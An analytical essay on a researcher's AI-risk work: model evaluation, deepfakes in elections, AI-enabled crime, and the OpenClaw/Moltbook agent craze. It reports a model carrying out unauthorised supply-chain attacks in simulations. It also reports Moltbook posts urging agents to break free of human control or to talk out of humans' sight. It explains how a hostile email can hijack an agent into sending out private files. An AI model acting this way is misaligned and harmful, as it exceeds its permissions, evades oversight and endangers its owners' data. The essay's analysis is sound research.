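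In September 2026 the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission. Such attacks reach their victims through software or suppliers they rely on. The August paper's category of misalignment, in which a system pursues its task in ways its designers did not intend, describes the model's behaviour better than careless adoption or malicious use.

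### Testing more than the model

The December report recommended evaluating AI systems with the sociotechnical framework that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had proposed that October. As a trial, it listed 16 tests for political disinformation, divided into layers for the model, its users and society. A tester might ask a model for many versions of one false story, run a survey experiment to see whether they changed anyone's mind, and then look at how far the public trusted the traditional media.

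This is a better guide to danger than a capability score, because a model that writes excellent propaganda does little harm if nobody sees or believes it. But the team did not carry out the tests or say how to combine the results into one judgement, so it is hard to know, for instance, how much public trust should offset a very persuasive model.

Janjeva and colleagues took the same approach in their July 2024 paper on malicious uses, drawing on the views of government practitioners as well as published research. A month earlier, Mercer, one of the co-authors, had published *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a more technical study of malicious code, with Tim Watson. Mercer and Watson (2024) found that security specialists disagreed about how much malicious software generative AI would produce.

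CREST lists several of the July paper's "inflection points". For extremism, one would be a model with enough social awareness to persuade people, especially if it could also look up material suited to each person. For attack planning, one would be a general model that could adapt to its surroundings and work with specialised tools or automated targeting. Many of these advances also have harmless uses. A more persuasive chatbot, for example, would help a charity raise money. An ability alone therefore does not prove danger, so evaluators also need intelligence about what particular groups are trying to do.

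Other researchers have since made the same case. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argued that testers must study whether attackers are adopting a tool and how much damage they could do with it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that safety testing still relied mostly on fixed benchmarks, outside ratings and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and called for testers to measure how much more harm a person can do with AI than without it. That is the right measure when a person is doing the work, but the user's skill matters less, and a test of the model alone reveals more, when an agent can carry out an attack by itself, as in the GPT-6 Astra simulations.

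### What the UK had done by late 2026

The clearest progress was in testing. The government announced its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, around the November 2023 summit, before the December report came out. Leading developers also promised not to release models until government agencies had tested them. Janjeva and his co-authors welcomed this but asked which companies counted as "leading" and what methods the testers would use. They wanted the institute to adopt the layered approach and keep a central register of generative AI models.

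By autumn 2026 AISI was regularly testing advanced models. Its research agenda also covers part of what the December CETaS report recommended. AISI lists the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people among its subjects, and is exploring ways to combat AI-made child sexual abuse material. There is no evidence that it took either subject from the report.

Outside auditing, which the August report recommended, has turned out to carry risks, because evaluators need deep access to a model and hostile states could exploit that access to steal the model or tamper with it. Louise Marie Hurel, who studied the problem at RUSI with two co-authors, called these risks "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised" in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. In October 2026 AISI described recent changes to the security of its own evaluations and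 said that work remained.

The August paper also suggested an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to help governments agree on the state of AI and its risks. The UK has helped to create a report similar to the panel's assessments of climate research. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, AISI published the second International AI Safety Report in 2026 with the support of more than 30 countries. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and the dangers it poses.

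None of this is the enforcement that the August report advised the government to explore. The institute was not a regulator when the government set it up, as the December report pointed out. Its testing does not show whether the UK has since adopted a model register, systematic incident reporting, coordinated watermarking or red lines for agents, or what became of licensing, registration and liability.

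## What has Janjeva said about AI in elections, online crime and autonomous agents?

Two months after the generative AI report came out, Janjeva talked to Dazed, a British culture magazine, about whether AI could swing an election. The interview quotes him directly, as does press coverage of a 2025 study of online crime. He co-wrote that study and a 2026 article on AI agents.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

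Countries with almost half of the world's population were due to vote in 2024, and there had already been worrying cases. In *Is AI really a threat to democracy?*, Greig (2024) described a fake recording that appeared two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader seemed to be plotting to rig the vote. A 48-hour halt to campaigning and media coverage made it difficult to rebut. The leader lost, though there is no evidence that the recording was the reason. In New Hampshire, automated phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in a primary.

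The 2020 RUSI paper warned that experts might expose a deepfake only after people had voted. In the interview, Janjeva was more concerned about several fakes that support each other. If a fake video shows the prime minister doing something disgraceful, fact-checkers may be able to prove that he or she was elsewhere. That is harder if the video comes with a fake article placing the prime minister at the scene, a fake recording of an interview given there and fake photographs.

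He also discussed bots, automated accounts that spread political messages, as networks of AI chatbots had done before Taiwan's recent election. Janjeva considered this a familiar method that now needed fewer people, since AI made the organisers "less reliant on humans to manage the process end to end".

China's Communist Party reportedly tried to influence the Taiwanese vote, but observers judged that it had little effect. Janjeva suggested that this might be because Taiwan had raised public awareness and prepared for the threat. Another possible explanation is that such campaigns rarely change votes anyway, which is roughly what the two other researchers in the article believed.

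One of them was Cristian Vaccari, a professor who studies digital technology in political communication. He said that campaigns, including disinformation campaigns, tend to have small effects unless an election is very close. The other, Zeve Sanderson of New York University, said that most of what people look at online is not political, and that misinformation reaches mainly a small group who already agree with it. He was more worried about local elections, where the candidates are little known and there may be no local newspaper left to check a story.

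Sanderson and Vaccari both thought AI could do other kinds of damage. Sanderson mentioned the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake. Vaccari feared that alarming news coverage of disinformation might itself reduce people's trust in elections. Public warnings about deepfakes, including Janjeva's, could have the same effect, although his were fairly restrained and did not predict that AI would change an election result.

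The evidence from 2024 mostly supports the doubters. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay drew on a 2025 review of the 2024 elections that they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They concluded that fears about AI had been overblown. Producing more misinformation does not mean that people see more of it, because attention is limited and the internet was already full of low-quality material that few people read. Better fakes do not necessarily persuade more people either. An old photograph with a false caption often convinces someone who wants to believe it, and viewers care more about who published a video than about how realistic it looks.

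This last point is relevant to Janjeva's example but does not refute it. He was talking about how hard a set of fakes is to disprove, whereas Simon and Altay were asking whether fakes change votes. A newsroom might spend a whole day disproving an elaborate hoax that had swayed almost no voters. That would be a real problem for the newsroom, but a smaller one than a stolen election.

Their review also has limits. They relied partly on experiments with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in which messages tailored to each reader were no more persuasive overall than general ones. Those messages were fixed, and a chatbot that can argue back might be more persuasive. They also assumed that voters can turn to news sources they trust, and conceded that AI content could matter more where little other information is available. Sanderson's local elections fit that description.

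### A study of online crime

It is easier to show that AI has helped criminals, because some of their victims can say how much money they lost. On 31 March 2025 CETaS published *AI and Serious Online Crime*, by Joe Burton, Professor of International Security at Lancaster University, with Janjeva and two others. Over four months, the team interviewed people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. They found that criminals were still at an early stage in using AI, but they also found widespread evidence of "a substantial acceleration".

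In the best-known case, a fraud in Hong Kong, an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's senior executives. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, by Lawal and Jones, summarised the discussion of this and other cases at a workshop that CETaS helped to run shortly before the report came out. Romance scammers were using language models to write affectionate messages, test different wordings and keep up conversations with several victims in different languages. Offenders were also using AI to make sexual abuse images of children. In one study of such images from a dark web forum, assessors judged 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same law as real ones.

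AI had also made phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, more convincing. Connor Jones explained in The Register that many of these emails used to be recognisable by their spelling mistakes, which AI lets criminals avoid even if they barely know the victim's language. Burton and his co-authors also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, particularly new Chinese ones with fewer safeguards.

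The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against organised crime, has since published figures that support part of the claim of a substantial acceleration. Its 2026 assessment, *SOC Online*, reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, had discovered 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, 65% of them in the most serious legal category. In July 2026 the NCA and the foundation warned parents that offenders were altering ordinary photographs of children shared online, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NCA Issues Warning to Parents As Shared Child Photos Exploited by AI*.

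The evidence on fraud is less clear. The National Crime Agency agreed that AI translation and better scripts were making scams harder to recognise, and that criminals used AI-made documents to get through identity checks. But it found no evidence in the incidents victims reported in 2025 that the overall threat had changed substantially, and it described improvements in AI-made malware as incremental. Criminals may therefore be using AI much more without committing much more fraud so far, perhaps because AI is replacing their older methods. Alternatively, the public may be reporting only a small part of the fraud.

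### The proposed taskforce, and "combatting AI with AI"

The report's main recommendation was an AI Crime Taskforce within the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the Home Office would pay for it and it would have several jobs:

- It would collect data from police forces about which AI tools criminals use, and keep a central database of them.
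- It would work out what stops criminals from adopting AI, then look for ways with industry and the security agencies to make adoption harder.
- It would help law enforcement take up AI tools of its own much faster.

The authors also wanted a working group on AI crime at Europol, the EU's police agency, and asked the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority when testing models for misuse. They wanted the NCA's intelligence about criminals to guide the testing more generally, consistent with Janjeva's 2024 paper on malicious uses of AI.

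A central database makes sense because one police force may see only a few cases. It would probably miss many cases, though, because neither the victim nor the police can usually tell whether AI wrote a phishing email. A deepfaked video call is easier to identify once the fraud comes to light.

Janjeva told reporters that AI would make it even harder for potential victims to tell what was real, and that agencies needed effective responses "including combatting AI with AI". ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* listed existing software that identified malicious actors in real time, searched large amounts of text and detected deepfakes and phishing. The phone company O2 had already built an AI "granny" called Daisy to waste scammers' time.

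The argument is strongest where criminals use automation, since officers cannot read millions of scam messages by hand. Software that identifies malicious actors could help find someone already running a scam, but it could also be used to guess who might commit a crime, a risk Janjeva knew well from his earlier work. The 2020 RUSI paper had advised against that use. The Stack noted that some British forces already used "predictive policing" tools, and that the Police Federation had found little public information about which AI tools forces had and how they used them.

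A lack of skills may be a more immediate obstacle. One academic told the researchers that there was an "enormous gap" between what the police could do technically and the nature of the problem. Buying AI tools would not be enough to close the gap, because officers who do not understand a tool cannot judge when it is wrong. Lawal and Jones reported that participants at the workshop worried about how anyone would challenge an AI result that began as intelligence, shaped an investigation and eventually became evidence in court. The researchers recommended more training, but they also wanted the police to adopt AI rapidly, and doing both well at once would be difficult.

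### What the government and the NCA did next

The NCA welcomed the report and said it would examine the recommendations closely. It added that one of its directors, Alex Murray, was already the first national policing lead for AI and was overseeing a strategy on the use of AI by criminals and law enforcement.

The government does not appear to have set up the AI Crime Taskforce. The closest equivalent is the Online Crime Centre, part of the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). The NCA, which leads the centre with the Home Office, named GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and City of London Police among its partners. K&L Gates' *UK Government's Fraud Strategy Framework 2026 to 2029* (2026) put the cost at £31 million and said the centre was expected to launch in April 2026 and focus first on fraud and high-volume cybercrime. Public bodies and companies would share data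 through the centre to spot trends and plan large operations.

That covers much of what the taskforce was meant to do about fraud. Organising the centre around a type of crime is defensible, because a bank wants to stop a fraudulent payment whether or not the fraudster used AI to write the email behind it. But a team responsible for AI across all kinds of crime might notice that fraudsters and child abusers are using the same image model, which a centre that starts with fraud could miss.

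Other parts of the advice resemble work by other bodies. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* reported on a national AI hub for the police, intended to speed up investigations and automate administration, which could free up 3,000 officers for other work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a programme that tests whether models help criminals, with experts acting as offenders. The programme also looks for "inflection points", the term Janjeva and his colleagues used in 2024. The institute's description is undated, and none of these bodies credits the CETaS report, so its influence on them is unknown.

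### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Janjeva's most recent work on AI agents, *Agentic AI in the Wild*, looks at what happened when members of the public started running agents at home. He wrote it with Carolyn Ashurst and Rick Hennessy, and CETaS published it on 12 February 2026, two weeks after the craze began.

The craze involved OpenClaw and Moltbook. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. It can manage email, book flights or negotiate a purchase. It usually runs all day, remembers its owner's preferences and suggests things to do without being asked. Moltbook is a social network where such agents post and reply to each other. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that had apparently founded a religion or were planning to talk where humans could not see them. Elon Musk called it the "very early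 stages of the singularity".

Janjeva and colleagues explained that people were behind many of the most famous posts on Moltbook. Some owners had told their agents to be provocative, while others had posted under an agent's name themselves. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but its database showed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each.

A badly configured database let outsiders read and change everything on Moltbook, and exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. The platform's creator, Matt Schlicht, had relied entirely on AI to write the code. The authors thought this practice, known as "vibe coding", was fine for a quick demonstration but dangerous for a public service unless human programmers did a lot more work on the code.

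Their main worry about OpenClaw was what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, read material from strangers and take actions. Most people would want all three from an assistant that handles their email. The combination is dangerous because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions hidden in what it reads. A stranger could therefore use an email to make the agent find private files and send them elsewhere.

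Removing any one of the three stops the attack. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, one that reads only trusted documents is hard for a stranger to reach, and one that cannot act cannot send anything out. But each removal also makes the agent less useful, as do many of the usual precautions, such as running it on a separate computer. OpenClaw's documentation says there is no "perfectly secure" way to set it up. Platformer's columnist tried the software and, in *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, called it unsafe without serious technical expertise and oversight.

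The authors wanted developers to make agents secure by default, because many users will never change the settings. They did not say how to do this while keeping all three features, and nobody else had a complete answer. They also expected people to take increasing risks until something went badly wrong. The red lines Janjeva helped propose in 2023 were mainly for places like power stations, and would have done little about an agent someone chose to install on a laptop.

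Well-meaning users create risks through ignorance and criminals do so through malice, but the article's most original point was that mischief creates risks too, as Moltbook showed. Journalists around the world were reporting on agents that made lobster jokes and complained about their "humans", which gave owners a good reason to stage more of it. According to the article, such pranks can mislead the public by making agents seem either more or less dangerous than they are.

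### Was Moltbook mostly people?

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, published the same day as the article, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of Moltbook was the work of people. OpenClaw agents normally check the site at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent should post fairly regularly unless its owner keeps stepping in. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, and took a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

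Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were somewhere in between. Li also traced six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account.

This supports the article's reading, but the percentages are less reliable than they look. Li could classify fewer than a fifth of the agents in the data, and an account may post irregularly for technical reasons. The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents needed new credentials. Li argues that human-run accounts came back first because autonomous ones had to wait for their owners to notice, but contradicts this elsewhere in the paper by attributing a surge of autonomous accounts to their coming back before the human-run ones, without needing their owners'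 help.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) provides better support, reporting that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours. Agents do not need to sleep, so this probably reflects when their owners were awake. The paper also reports signs of coordination, such as identical posts or numbered names, among 13.7% of the agents.

Money seems to have been at least as important a motive as mischief. The largest coordinated operation that Zhang and colleagues found was promoting a cryptocurrency token, and Li found that advertising increased after the shutdown. Janjeva and his co-authors mentioned people who used sensational posts to sell products, but their list of ignorance, malice and mischief doesn't obviously cover such people, for example someone who invents a robot religion to attract customers.

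The studies also help test the article's claim that security was the legitimate worry. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of these were manipulative or abusive in tone, though the researchers warned that their software might have flagged too many posts as manipulative. Only 1.48% of all posts were plainly malicious, such as attempts to steal credentials. That is still 3,378 posts in just over two weeks, on a site whose readers may have access to somebody's email. 10a Labs argued that it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

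Post scores are poor evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view that the most effective attacks were social rather than technical. They based this view on the four highest-scoring posts, which all urged agents to "awaken" or break free of human control. Three of the four came from accounts that Li identified as part of a bot farm, and the top post had 730,718 votes in a dataset of 27,269 agents, so somebody had almost certainly inflated the count. Zhang and colleagues also classed 4.9% of replies to attacks as compliant, but an agent that agrees in a reply has not necessarily done anything on its owner's computer.

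The article had briefly raised the possibility that interactions among many agents could create new risks, and later evidence on this is reassuring. *Mind Viruses* (2026) includes a search of Moltbook posts up to 18 March for messages that agents were passing to each other. In every apparent case, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts, and the messages soon disappeared once those accounts stopped. The keyword search was rough, and agents may become better at spreading ideas. The search also provides little evidence about the theft of private data, since a single post can reach thousands of agents without any of them repeating it.
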